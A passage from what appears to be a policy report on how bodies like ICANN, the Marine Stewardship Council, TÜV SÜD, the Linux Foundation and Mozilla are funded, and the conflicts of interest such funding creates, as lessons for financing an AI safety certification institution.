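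ICANN had to consent to the sale because PIR's contract had a change-of-control clause. According to Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*, ICANN said in December 2019 that it lacked the authority to act on the sale. ICANN asked PIR for more information three times between then and April 2020. Nonprofits protested for months, and PIR responded by offering extra public-interest commitments.

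On 30 April 2020, ICANN's board refused consent to the sale of .org. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Stakeholder Feedback and AG Intervention Halt the Sale of .ORG* (2020) quotes the board's view that the sale would create "unacceptable uncertainty" over the future of the third-largest registry. The board objected that PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt, which its customers might have to pay for. Murphy's *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (2020) reports Ethos's reply that the refusal set a "dangerous precedent". Vint Cerf, a former chair of ICANN's board, had supported the sale.

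The refusal is good evidence that ICANN doesn't simply do what registries want, but ICANN was also under legal pressure. iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital* notes that California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, had urged it to withhold consent about two weeks earlier. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggests that ICANN may have compared the difficulty of fighting Ethos in court with that of fighting the attorney general. It's impossible to know what the board would have done if he hadn't intervened.

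The dispute over prices went on for much longer. Namecheap had challenged the removal of the caps in February 2020 through ICANN's independent review process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has followed its bylaws. In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws. According to Domain Name Wire's *ICANN on Namecheap decision it was a mixed bag* (2023), the panel found that ICANN had not been transparent enough and that its board should have made the decision about the caps itself. The panel recommended that ICANN hire an economist to study whether .org needed price caps.

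ICANN obtained an economic report, but Namecheap thought ICANN had done too little and in 2024 filed a lawsuit in California and a second review case. In November 2024 the board reconsidered the matter and kept the contracts without price caps, according to ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024). In mid-2025 the California court ruled that it couldn't force ICANN to reopen talks on prices. Namecheap later dropped its second review case, according to the Coordination Center for TLD RU's *Namecheap drops ICANN litigation*.

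Namecheap therefore won its challenge on procedure, but ICANN never restored the caps. In ICANN's favour, a fair procedure can still lead to the same decision, and its board eventually considered economic evidence. But the board only reconsidered the caps five years after ICANN had removed them, halfway through the ten-year contract. An AI institution's review panel would need to work much faster. If a developer persuaded the institution to drop a test without following its own rules, a ruling three years later would come after several generations of models. The panel should be able to restore the test while the institution reconsiders.

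### Selling the text of standards

Standards bodies control the copyright in their documents, which is much simpler than a naming system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has national members such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Committees made up largely of company employees write the standards, usually without pay from the standards body, and ISO and its members sell copies. Selling copies only works if people who don't pay can't read the text.

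Selling copies of standards helps a standards body stay independent, because no single customer can threaten the budget if thousands of businesses each buy a few documents. Companies can still influence a standard through the employees they send to the committee, but buying copies doesn't give them that influence.

Selling standards harms the public interest when those standards become part of the law. In the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body has written at the European Commission's request, regulators presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. A small toymaker could therefore have to buy several documents to learn the easiest way to obey the law, as could a parent who wanted to know what "safe" meant.

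Carl Malamud, an American campaigner for free access to the law, challenged this through his organisation Public.Resource.Org. Together with an Irish group, Right to Know, it asked the Commission for four harmonised standards and went to court when the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour. The court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so people should have free access to them, as Kanevskaia explains in *Is it really all about the money*.

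The two sides read the judgment differently. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, said they still held copyright and could limit how others reproduce the documents. Lawyers for the winning side said that national bodies could no longer sell the documents and that the system needed a "full reset". Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the judgment requires active publication, not just access on request, and also weakens the case for copyright.

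CEN and CENELEC may be right about the law, but that wouldn't protect much of their members' income. A company that can read a standard for free has little reason to buy it, even if copyright stops it from printing copies for its customers.

The court extended free access in April 2026. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* reports that, under case C-155/24, individuals must also have access to international standards that an EU directive refers to. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?* reports that some European countries have responded with public funding, while others are moving towards certification. DIN is looking to artificial intelligence and data products.

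Selling a safety standard looks like a poor way to fund an AI institution. The standard would be most valuable if European law relied on it, since every developer selling in Europe would then want to read it, but the institution might then have to let people read it for free. Even if it could charge, it would earn little. If 10,000 companies each paid $200 for a copy, the institution would earn $2 million, about a quarter of what METR spent in 2024, and most of them wouldn't pay again until a new edition came out. Charging would also keep the safety advice from the small developers who most need it.

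### FASB and the IFRS Foundation

Accounting standard-setters allow an unusually direct comparison between voluntary and compulsory funding. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit body, writes the accounting rules for companies listed in the United States. Its money used to come from contributions by companies and accounting firms and from sales of its publications. After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced the contributions with a compulsory annual support fee. Under section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies pay this fee broadly in proportion to their market value.

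A company with 3% of the total market value pays about 3% of the fee, and it can't withhold payment over a new rule it dislikes. The fee also made FASB less dependent on selling its standards. In 2023 its parent foundation made the full online version free to the public.

FASB's treatment of stock options gives some idea of the difference a compulsory fee makes. In 1994 it dropped a plan to make companies deduct the value of employees' stock options from their profits, after fierce opposition from companies and senators. In 2004, with the fee in place, it adopted the rule despite another campaign against it. The new funding probably helped, but the Enron scandal had also made it much harder for companies to defend accounts that overstated their profits.

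A compulsory fee makes a standard-setter more dependent on the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reviews FASB's fee every year. CFO Dive reports that about two months before approving the 2026 fee, the SEC cut the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, by 9.4% and that board's support fee by 18.4%. Some observers expected the cuts to weaken the board's enforcement. Listed companies couldn't have cut the board's budget by refusing to pay, but they could lobby the SEC for a weaker inspector.

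The IFRS Foundation oversees the international accounting standards that the European Union, Japan and many other economies use, but it can't tax any of them. Governments, companies and accounting firms contribute voluntarily, although some countries raise their share through a local levy. The foundation also earns money from its publications.

The danger of this arrangement was clear before Enron collapsed. In 2001 Enron considered donating to the foundation's predecessor, and in an email that US senators later released, one of its executives wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the standard-setters. The email doesn't show that the standard-setters would have granted it. But even being asked that question would be awkward for an AI evaluator that had invited a developer to donate.

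Voluntary funding also makes planning difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reports that the IFRS Foundation's income fell from £68 million in 2024 to £66 million in 2025, and that the foundation acknowledges it needs a new funding model. It made a surplus of £1.7 million before tax, after a loss of £1.6 million the previous year. However, the IFRS Foundation (2026) attributes the result partly to the timing of some contributions and to technology spending and recruitment that it postponed until 2026. The surplus therefore doesn't prove that its funding is stable. The foundation had £49.2 million in reserves, according to Accounting Today's *IFRS highlights cut costs, new standards in annual report*, or about nine months' income.

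### What an AI institution could copy

| Body | What it controls | Who pays | What a company or country loses if it won't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Entries in the root zone | Registries and registrars, by contract | Its place in the naming system |
| ISO and its members | Copyright in standards | Buyers of copies | Access to the text, though less so in the EU |
| FASB | US accounting rules | Listed companies, by law | It can't lawfully refuse |
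| IFRS Foundation | International accounting standards | Voluntary contributors and buyers of publications | Often nothing, since it can keep using the standards |

Several of ICANN's arrangements would suit an AI institution. ICANN publishes its contracts and charges its standard fees to companies of very different sizes. It has the right to refuse a change of control, which mattered a great deal for .org. Its transaction fees don't depend on price, so it had nothing to gain when .org became more valuable. A flat fee would give an AI institution the same advantage.

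ICANN's reserve is worth copying too. Suppose the institution in the earlier budget spent only the $172.5 million a year it would have left without Amazon, and saved the other $110 million. Saving $230 million, enough to cover 16 months of expenses, would take just over two years. After that, the institution could lose its largest payer without making immediate cuts, and it could spend some of the extra income on research.

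The institution couldn't copy ICANN's control of the root zone, the list of the internet's top-level domains. If two companies both ran a .com, the same address could lead to two different websites, so almost everyone benefits from a single list run by one body. AI models don't need this kind of coordination, because they work even if their developers follow different safety rules or none. The institution could keep a register of approved models, but removing a model from it wouldn't stop the model from working.

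ICANN's own accounts suggest that voluntary fees can raise much less than the amount requested. Country domains such as .uk appear in the root zone like .com, but their registries pay ICANN voluntarily, and ICANN could hardly remove a country's domain because its registry hadn't paid. Domain Incite reports that ICANN's 2013 guidelines would have raised up to $4 million a year if all 255 of the registries they covered had followed them. In the last year reported, only 109 country domains paid anything, for a total of $2.1 million. Registries from the UK, Israel and Russia had cut or stopped their payments, and fewer than half of all country registries had ever paid.

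AI's closest equivalent to a shared resource is probably the supply of advanced chips and the large data centres that house them. A developer cut off from both couldn't train a frontier model. But Nvidia, Amazon and other companies own these, and they have no obvious reason to hand control to a safety institution. The US government let ICANN take over the existing root zone, so ICANN didn't have to buy or build it. An AI institution would probably need similar help from a government, or an agreement with the chip makers and cloud companies to supply only developers that had signed its licence. Competition authorities might well treat such an agreement as an illegal boycott.

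## Certification bodies that live on licensing a mark

Any institution can create a certification mark, whereas an AI institution can't copy ICANN's control of the internet's naming system. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a London charity, licenses a blue label for seafood from fisheries that meet its standard. Companies paid about £34 million to use the label in the year to March 2026, which makes the MSC one of the closest precedents for an AI safety institution funded by licence fees.

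### Fees for inspection and fees for the mark

The owner of a mark usually writes the standard but leaves inspections to firms that a separate accreditation body has approved as competent. A company found to comply with the standard can then sign a licence and pay to show the mark.

Inspection fees and royalties create different incentives. A company pays for an inspection whether it passes or fails, so the inspector's main temptation is to be lenient in order to be hired again. A royalty is a percentage of the sales of products that carry the mark, so the mark's owner earns nothing from a company that fails and most from one that passes and sells a lot.

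Some bodies charge both inspection and licence fees. The Nordic Swan Ecolabel charges a one-off application fee for examining a company's documents and visiting it, then an annual licence fee. FLOCERT, which certifies Fairtrade producers and traders, relies on fees from the organisations it inspects, according to its *Fee system*. Fisheries seeking MSC certification hire and pay accredited firms to assess them, and the MSC receives nothing for the assessment.

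### What the Marine Stewardship Council charges

Fisheries pay no royalties either. These come from the companies that put the label on products for consumers, at rates the Marine Stewardship Council sets by the size of their labelled sales:

| Labelled sales | Royalty on net wholesale value |
|---|---|
| Up to £10 million | 0.5% |
| £10 million to £20 million | 0.45% |
| £20 million to £30 million | 0.4% |
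| £30 million to £40 million | 0.35% |
| Above £40 million | 0.3% |

If each rate applies only to the sales within its band, a company with £50 million of labelled sales pays £200,000, or 0.4% of those sales. It also pays the Marine Stewardship Council an annual fee of between £200 and £4,000. The royalty rates fall as sales rise to encourage large companies to label more products, according to the council's *Revised MSC royalty fee structure to reduce supply chain costs*.

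The label also imposes duties on companies that don't catch fish. Every company in the supply chain needs a certificate showing that it keeps certified fish separate and can trace it. This requirement works much like a flow-down clause. Nearly 6,000 companies held such certificates in March 2025.

The Marine Stewardship Council's *Trustees’ Report and Consolidated Accounts for the Year Ended 31st March 2025* (2025) shows that royalties brought in £28.25 million of the MSC's £33.73 million income, or 84%, and annual fees another 9%. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Marine Stewardship Council* shows donations falling from £2.41 million in 2022 to £253,000 in 2025, while total income rose by almost £4 million. A mark can therefore replace donors, but the MSC relied on charitable foundations for years before enough shoppers knew the label. In its own consumer surveys, awareness was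 still only 37% in 2016, almost 20 years after its founding, and reached 53% in 2026.

The Marine Stewardship Council's total income grew to £36.9 million in the year to March 2026, according to its *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood*. That is about six times what METR spent in 2024.

Sales of labelled seafood grew from 1.2 million tonnes in the year to March 2024, as World Fishing reported, to 1.5 million tonnes two years later. The catch of the fisheries in the programme was about 15.5 million tonnes in both years. The MSC earned more because companies put the label on more of the fish already in the programme. Labelled sales still have plenty of room to grow, since labelled products weigh only about a tenth as much as the catch, although some of the difference is heads, bones and other waste.

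The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) has thousands of licensees, but its income is still vulnerable. Whitefish and tuna make up about three-quarters of labelled sales, so a problem with either would affect many licensees at once. Any brand can also stop using the label. The MSC's trustees list dependence on "a single charging point for 90% of MSC's revenue" as a major risk, and aim to hold enough in reserve to cover nine to 12 months of spending.

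### How the Forest Stewardship Council charges

Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. It certifies forests and the companies that process or sell their wood. Most of its income comes from an Annual Administration Fee, which it bills to inspection firms. They pass the cost on to the companies they certify.

The fee for a forest depends mainly on its area and type. For a sawmill or a printer, it depends on turnover in forest products, so the FSC needs detailed rules about accounts. FSC (2025) guidance, for example, covers how to convert currencies and what turnover to assume for a small company that hasn't completed a financial year. A company pays for as long as it holds a certificate, even if it labels few products, which should make the FSC's income steadier than a pure royalty would.

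The number of companies with FSC supply-chain certificates roughly doubled in the decade to 2024, to about 60,000. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FSC stopped trade in certified wood from Russia and Belarus, and its certified forest area fell from more than 200 million hectares to about 160 million. Like the MSC, the FSC has grown by licensing more businesses without certifying more of the resource it was set up to protect.

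### Do royalties reward lower standards?

Critics of the MSC argue that it has a financial reason to write a standard that large fisheries can pass. It earns about £23 in royalties and annual fees for each tonne of labelled seafood. If a fishery that supplies 100,000 tonnes of labelled products a year lost its certificate, the MSC would lose about £2.3 million a year, unless brands replaced its fish with other certified fish.

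The inspection firms have their own reason to be lenient. Jennifer Jacquet, Daniel Pauly and colleagues argued in *Seafood stewardship in crisis* (2010) that a firm which interprets the standard generously can expect more work, including the annual audits that follow a successful assessment.

Conservation groups can formally object to a certification, and an independent adjudicator hears the objection. Claire Christian and colleagues reviewed 19 of these objections in 2013 and found that only one had stopped a fishery from being certified. They concluded that the standard was too lenient and left too much to the inspectors' discretion. Two MSC scientists replied that objections had improved the assessments even when the fishery passed. That may be true, but a better assessment won't satisfy a group that thinks the fishery should have failed.

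Researchers also disagree about whether MSC-certified stocks are overfished. Rainer Froese and Alexander Proelss (2012) found that 31% of the certified stocks for which they had data were overfished and still being fished too heavily. The MSC's scientists objected that they used a stricter definition of overfishing than fisheries managers normally use. Another 2012 study, whose authors included MSC staff, found that 74% of certified stocks were above the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, compared with 44% of uncertified ones. Both findings could be right, since certified fish can be a better choice than uncertified fish and still fall short of what shoppers think the label means.

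None of this research isolates the effect of royalties. The MSC might have chosen an achievable standard because it wanted to influence large fisheries, and it would have had that reason even if donors had covered all its costs.

The MSC's latest standard gives the critics better evidence. Many fisheries reacted badly when the MSC released version 3 in 2023. In their accounts, the trustees list the reaction as a major risk and say the MSC is responding with a derogation (a temporary exemption) and with revisions intended partly to increase fisheries' confidence. Fisheries that already hold a certificate now have until November 2030 to adopt the updated version. Some of the new requirements may have been unworkable, but the MSC gets more than 90% of its income from sales of certified fish, so it can't easily prove that it gave way for that reason alone.

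The Marine Stewardship Council's (MSC's) main defence is that it receives no money for assessments. Independent experts carry them out, other experts review them, and an outside body oversees the inspection firms. This is a good answer to the charge that the MSC sells certificates, but it doesn't address whether royalties affect the standard. A separate board oversees licensing and fees, but in March 2026 three of its five members were also MSC trustees and a fourth was the MSC's chief executive.

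The MSC's more convincing defence is that it has given up income. Mackerel and herring fisheries in the north-east Atlantic lost their certification, and their products lost the label, after governments failed to agree on how to share the catch. The fishing companies couldn't have fixed this by themselves, so the MSC could have justified an exemption. The MSC also spends 5% of its royalties on helping fisheries improve, which is a way to increase royalties without lowering the standard, because more fisheries can pass. The fund has awarded about £9 million since 2019.

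The FSC has faced similar criticism. Greenpeace International, one of its early members, left in 2018 because it thought the FSC protected forests inconsistently. The FSC's supporters point to its voting rules, which divide power equally between environmental, social and economic members, so companies can't change the standard without support from the other two groups. An AI institution could likewise give developers only a third of the votes on its standard, even if they paid all the fees. To weaken the standard, developers would then need support from people who had nothing to gain from the change.

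### Inspectors that insurers backed

Safety certification began with people who would lose money if an inspector made a mistake. Koivula and Tlaie describe how the association that became the first TÜV both inspected and insured steam boilers. If a boiler it had passed exploded, its members could have to pay for the damage. Prussia and other German states later accepted such associations' inspections in place of their own. Today's TÜV companies mostly charge clients for testing and no longer insure what they inspect, so they have lost that incentive to be careful.

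Underwriters Laboratories (UL) started in Chicago in 1894, when electric lighting was new and often caused fires. Its founder, William Merrill, had examined the wiring at the World's Fair there the year before. Fire insurers paid for his early tests because they covered the damage from fires. Within about two decades, UL could support itself on fees from manufacturers, including charges for labels on approved products.

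UL's income then came from the companies it tested, but insurers and local building inspectors still cared whether its label was reliable. A manufacturer in practice needed the label to sell electrical goods in most American cities. UL's position weakened from 1988, when the federal workplace safety regulator began approving rival laboratories, which could test products against UL's own standards.

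In 2012 UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, while nonprofit bodies kept research and standards writing. UL Solutions listed its shares in New York in April 2024. The nonprofit that writes the standards received all of the about $950 million raised in the sale, and kept more than 80% of the shares and nearly all the votes.

The listing gave the nonprofit that writes UL's standards a far larger endowment than most safety organisations have, and no manufacturer can take it away. But the testing company now has outside shareholders who expect its profits to grow. The nonprofit's wealth also depends on the testing company's share price, which could bias it towards writing too many standards, since each new one creates more products to test. Meanwhile, competition from other laboratories pushes the testers to be quick and cheap. Nobody seems to have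 published a study of whether UL's tests became more lenient after 2012 or 2024.

An AI institution considering a similar split should probably sell all its shares in the testing company. If it kept them, a finding that the company had certified a dangerous model would reduce the value of its endowment.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud killed 272 people, counting two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, one of the largest TÜV companies, had certified that the dam was stable.

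Brazilian law made the certificate very valuable to Vale, the mining company that owned the dam. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains that a specialist auditor's declaration had to reach the national mining agency twice a year. Without one, Vale would have had to stop using the dam.

TÜV SÜD's engineers knew the dam had problems. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, the subsidiary reported faulty drainage in March 2018, and Vale largely ignored its recommendations. The engineers then found that the dam fell short of the required safety factor, which compares a dam's strength with the load on it. A factor of 1 means the dam is about to fail. Press reports after the collapse put the result at 1.09, although experts advising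 Vale had recommended at least 1.3. The engineers switched to a different calculation method and declared the dam stable.

Prosecutors in Minas Gerais blame commercial pressure. They obtained internal emails from May 2018 which, in their view, suggest that the Brazilian staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to Vale. In one email, widely quoted in newspapers in 2019, an engineer predicted that Vale would ask whether the team would sign if the dam didn't pass. The prosecutors also say that other certifiers had already warned about the dam. If they are right, Vale found an auditor who would give it the answer it needed, as plants in Gujarat did.

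TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It says its subsidiary followed Brazilian rules and technical standards, and that the dam was stable when the subsidiary issued the declarations. It adds that Brazilian officials inspected the dam two months before the collapse and raised no safety concerns, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certificate caused the disaster. The German parent company also says it played no part in issuing the declarations.

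The courts have so far established much less than the prosecutors allege. A court banned TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in Brazil, but no court appears to have decided whether its engineers gave in to pressure. There are three sets of proceedings:

- In a civil case in Munich, about 1,500 relatives and survivors, along with two municipalities, want more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD. They argue that if it had refused the certificate, the authorities would have evacuated people. The judges are applying Brazilian law, and spent three days in May 2026 hearing an expert explain it, as Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) recounts. They began hearing TÜV SÜD's engineers on 2 December and aren't expected to rule before 2027.
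- In Brazil, the criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in February 2026. In June the country's Superior Court of Justice considered requests that could have voided the case, according to Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*. One engineer told the Munich court in December that he still faced charges there.
- Prosecutors in Munich have investigated a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* reports that they still hadn't decided whether to charge him by December 2026. The time limit runs out in January 2029. ECCHR, a human rights organisation, supports the people who filed the complaint.

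The main factual dispute in Munich is over what the German manager knew. A lawyer for the claimants told dpa-AFX (*270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*) that worried Brazilian staff gave the manager a presentation, and that the company then decided to certify the dam. But the first engineer to testify said he hadn't discussed technical questions with his German colleague.

These delays weaken the deterrent for other certifiers. Suppose a certifier thinks there's a 1% chance that a dam will collapse and that it will have to pay €600 million eight years later. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year, the expected cost today is only about €2.8 million. The certifier could easily earn more profit than that from a large mining company over several years. Its reputation would suffer too, but its managers might expect to have left by then.

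### Why kosher certification works

Kosher certifiers also rely on fees from the companies they inspect, but their record is much better. Food companies hire an agency to check that their ingredients and equipment comply with Jewish dietary law, and the agency lets them print its symbol on the packet. *Kosher* (2013), by the law professor Timothy Lytton, traces how this became a reliable system in the United States after a very bad start. In early 20th-century New York, butchers often paid their own supervisors directly, and by some estimates about half the meat they sold as kosher wasn't.

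Shoppers can't taste whether food is kosher, so most of them couldn't catch a dishonest agency. Lytton gives much of the credit for keeping agencies honest to a small group of very observant customers, who ask questions, report suspicious products and quickly spread news of an agency's mistakes. Companies want the symbol partly to reach these customers. If these customers stop trusting the symbol, it loses much of its value, even though most people who buy kosher food are less strict.

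The agencies also have to check one another. A biscuit certified by one agency may contain a flavouring certified by another. If the flavouring's agency carelessly approves something that isn't kosher, the biscuit isn't kosher either, and the reputation of the biscuit's agency suffers. An agency can refuse to accept ingredients that a careless rival has approved, and the rival's clients then have trouble selling to other kosher manufacturers. Competition therefore gives the agencies a reason to catch each other's mistakes, whereas rating agencies before 2008 mostly competed to please the banks.

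It also helps that the factory pays the agency and the agency pays the inspector, so an inspector who reports a problem isn't accusing his own employer. The largest agency, the Orthodox Union, has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. Many inspectors also have a sincere religious commitment to getting it right. An AI institution could copy the pay arrangements but couldn't get as many clients.

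Lytton's evidence is mostly historical. Nobody has sent a second inspector to a random sample of kosher factories, as Duflo and colleagues did with polluting plants in Gujarat, so the agencies' true error rate is unknown. But the agencies' competitors and most demanding customers generally trust the major ones, even though they have strong reasons to expose mistakes.

### Would buyers of AI notice a bad certificate?

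Buyers would notice some failures quickly. If a certified model leaked a bank's customer data or invented legal cases, the bank would probably find out within months and could complain about the certificate. Outside researchers also attack new public models and often publish ways around the safeguards within days of release, which would embarrass a certifier that had called those safeguards strong.

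Buyers would be much slower to notice that a certificate had missed the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a careless certifier approves products that each have a 1% chance of a serious accident every year. If the products are 1,000 boilers, about ten will have serious accidents in the first year, and buyers will know that the inspections are bad. If the products are six frontier developers' models, there is a 74% chance that none will have a serious accident in five years. By then each developer will have replaced its models several times, and the certifier will still have a perfect record to show buyers.

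As Scholl warned, many of the people at risk won't be buyers. Those who lived and worked below the Brumadinho dam never chose TÜV SÜD and had no way to check its calculations. Buyers also never see the models that developers use only internally, so they can't notice problems with those models' certificates.

AI certifiers could have some of the same incentives as kosher agencies if they relied on each other's work. A body that certifies medical software would have to trust the certificate of the model the software runs on, and would look bad if that certificate were wrong. So it would have a reason to repeat some of the tests, and it could refuse to certify software built on a model whose certifier it didn't trust. But it would mostly look for faults that could hurt patients. Testing for wider dangers requires different expertise, and often access that only the developer can give.

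## Open-source foundations and their commercial income

A certification body can charge for its mark because companies can't lawfully show it without a licence. Anyone may use, copy and change open-source software for free, yet some of the organisations behind it take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An AI safety institution that gave away its tests and monitoring tools so that every developer could use them would also need something else to sell.

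Open-source software costs money to maintain after its release, because someone has to fix security flaws, review outside contributions and run the servers that deliver updates. Volunteers do much of this work, and a company that relies on them has little reason to pay if it thinks others will. Before 2014, OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, received about $2,000 a year in donations. Then researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords from servers' memory, and about a dozen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. In the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), board chair Nithya Ruff warns that some critical infrastructure still depends on volunteers who may lack security training.

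### Membership of the Linux Foundation

The Linux Foundation, a US trade association, hosts the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. It also hosts many other projects, including PyTorch, which AI researchers use to build models. It forecast revenue of $311.3 million for 2025, with 43% from memberships and donations, 27% from services to individual projects, and most of the rest from events and training. Only $8.4 million, or 3% of its spending, was for the Linux kernel.

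Linux Foundation membership comes in tiers. KernelCI (2018), a project that tests the Linux kernel, listed the fees as $500,000 a year for the top tier, $100,000 for gold, and $5,000 to $20,000 for everyone else, depending on their number of employees. Softpedia's *The Linux Foundation no longer allows community representation* reports that in 2016 the top tier filled ten board seats, gold members three and the lowest tier one. A huge company could therefore join for $20,000, and the most obvious benefit of paying $480,000 more was a seat on the board.

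The foundation's 2025 board had 23 directors, 18 of them from member companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the 2018 rate, 15 top-tier members would pay a total of $7.5 million a year, or 2.4% of the foundation's revenue, though large companies also pay to join separate projects and sponsor events. The foundation could easily absorb the loss of any one membership fee. But the member companies' majority on the board would be unacceptable for a body that had to judge their products.

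Individual supporters who paid the Linux Foundation $99 a year used to elect two of its directors, according to Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board*. In January 2016 the foundation took away their vote without an official announcement, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Eliminates Individual Membership*. Matthew Garrett, the Linux developer who publicised the change, pointed out that Karen Sandler had recently said she would stand for election. She ran a charity that was funding a lawsuit against VMware, a member company, for allegedly breaking Linux's licence. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, replied that the balance between company and community directors hadn't changed. The 2025 board still had three at-large directors. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but the supporters had no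 power to stop the change.

The foundation's main safeguard is that its board controls money and leaves the code to others. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, and the maintainers under him decide what goes into the kernel. The foundation pays Torvalds, but he owns the Linux trademark. Some projects also give their technical leaders a say in spending. At the Cloud Foundry Foundation, for example, the chair of the technical committee sits on the governing board with one representative from each top-tier member, and can warn them about a bad decision but can't outvote them.

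Evidence on how well this separation works is mostly anecdotal. In 2010 the Linux kernel's maintainers removed Android code that Google had contributed, because nobody was looking after it, and it didn't return until 2012. Google's money evidently couldn't keep the code in. But in October 2024 the project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its official list of maintainers because of sanctions. That pressure came from governments rather than paying members, but it still changed who could maintain the code.

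Companies hardly need the board to influence Linux, because they employ most of the people who write the kernel. This influence does little harm when a company wants Linux to work with its new chip, but it could do a lot in AI safety. If AI developers' employees wrote most of an institution's tests, the tests would probably concentrate on problems the developers already knew how to fix, even if no director ever interfered.

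### Mozilla's contract with Google

Mozilla gets most of its money from one customer, Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's free Firefox browser. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns the company that runs the browser.

Safekipedia's *Mozilla Corporation* puts Google's share of the company's income at 95% in 2005 and about 86% in 2024. Royalties, which come mainly from search contracts, have changed much more in amount. They were $323 million in 2014, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014*, and the foundation's later accounts show $528 million in 2021 and $495 million in 2023. Subscriptions and advertising were supposed to reduce the dependence, but they brought in only $65 million in 2023, down from $76 million the year before.

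In late 2014 Mozilla agreed to replace Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States, reportedly for $375 million a year. Many users disliked Yahoo and switched back to Google. Mozilla ended the contract and returned to Google in 2017, after Verizon bought Yahoo. A change-of-control clause reportedly let Mozilla leave if it found Yahoo's buyer unsuitable and still collect the payments.

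Mozilla would lose most of its income if its deal with Google ended, while Google would barely be affected. According to evidence in the US antitrust case against Google, the company spent $26.3 billion in 2021 on default placement in browsers and phones. Mozilla's royalties for that year, even if they all came from Google, were 2% of that amount.

The antitrust case made this dependence public. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a search monopoly, partly through contracts for default placement. The government then asked him to ban the payments. Mozilla's chief financial officer testified in May 2025 that a ban would force deep cuts and might put Firefox out of business. In a brief that month, Mozilla (2025) asked the court to avoid remedies that would harm browser competition.

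The judge largely agreed. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) barred Google from signing exclusive contracts but let it keep paying, because a ban on payments would impose substantial and in some cases "crippling" harm on its partners and others. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that the payments can't depend on exclusivity and that each agreement can last at most one year. Google also can't stop Firefox from promoting rival search engines or AI services, which Mozilla's *Defending an open web* says gives browsers more flexibility. But a one-year contract is a poor basis for hiring engineers.

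According to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026), Mehta thought that browser makers might keep Google as the default even if it paid them nothing, or else accept money from a worse search engine. This reasoning was awkward for Mozilla because Google has reason to pay it hundreds of millions only if Mozilla might plausibly choose Microsoft's Bing, and Mozilla's own research suggests that switching to Bing would sharply reduce its revenue.

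Both sides have appealed:

- Google asked the appeals court in May 2026 to overturn the whole ruling, as MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports. It argued that it had won its position fairly.
- In July, the Justice Department and the states asked the court to consider banning the payments after all, according to Perlman (2026), in *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*.
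- Mozilla warned in August that a ban could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", in words that MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026) quotes.
- The states repeated their request in October. Dreid (2026), in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, quotes their argument that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the gains from its past conduct.

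Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026.

After Mehta ruled that Google broke competition law, Mozilla, a nonprofit that exists to keep the internet open, twice filed court briefs to defend payments from Google, without Google having to ask. Mozilla says it supports neither side in the wider case, and it may well be right that a ban would leave people with fewer browsers. It has also been willing to upset Google. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many tracking cookies by default, which makes online advertising less profitable.

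An AI institution that gets most of its licence income from one developer could end up in the same position. A government proposing to restrict that developer's main product might ask the institution for expert advice, even though the restriction could threaten the institution's own survival.

Mozilla's savings make its position less desperate than its court filings suggest. At the end of 2023 it had net assets of $1.34 billion, equal to about 2.7 years of royalties. If it could sell enough of those assets, it would have time to shrink or find other income.

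### WordPress and the 8% demand

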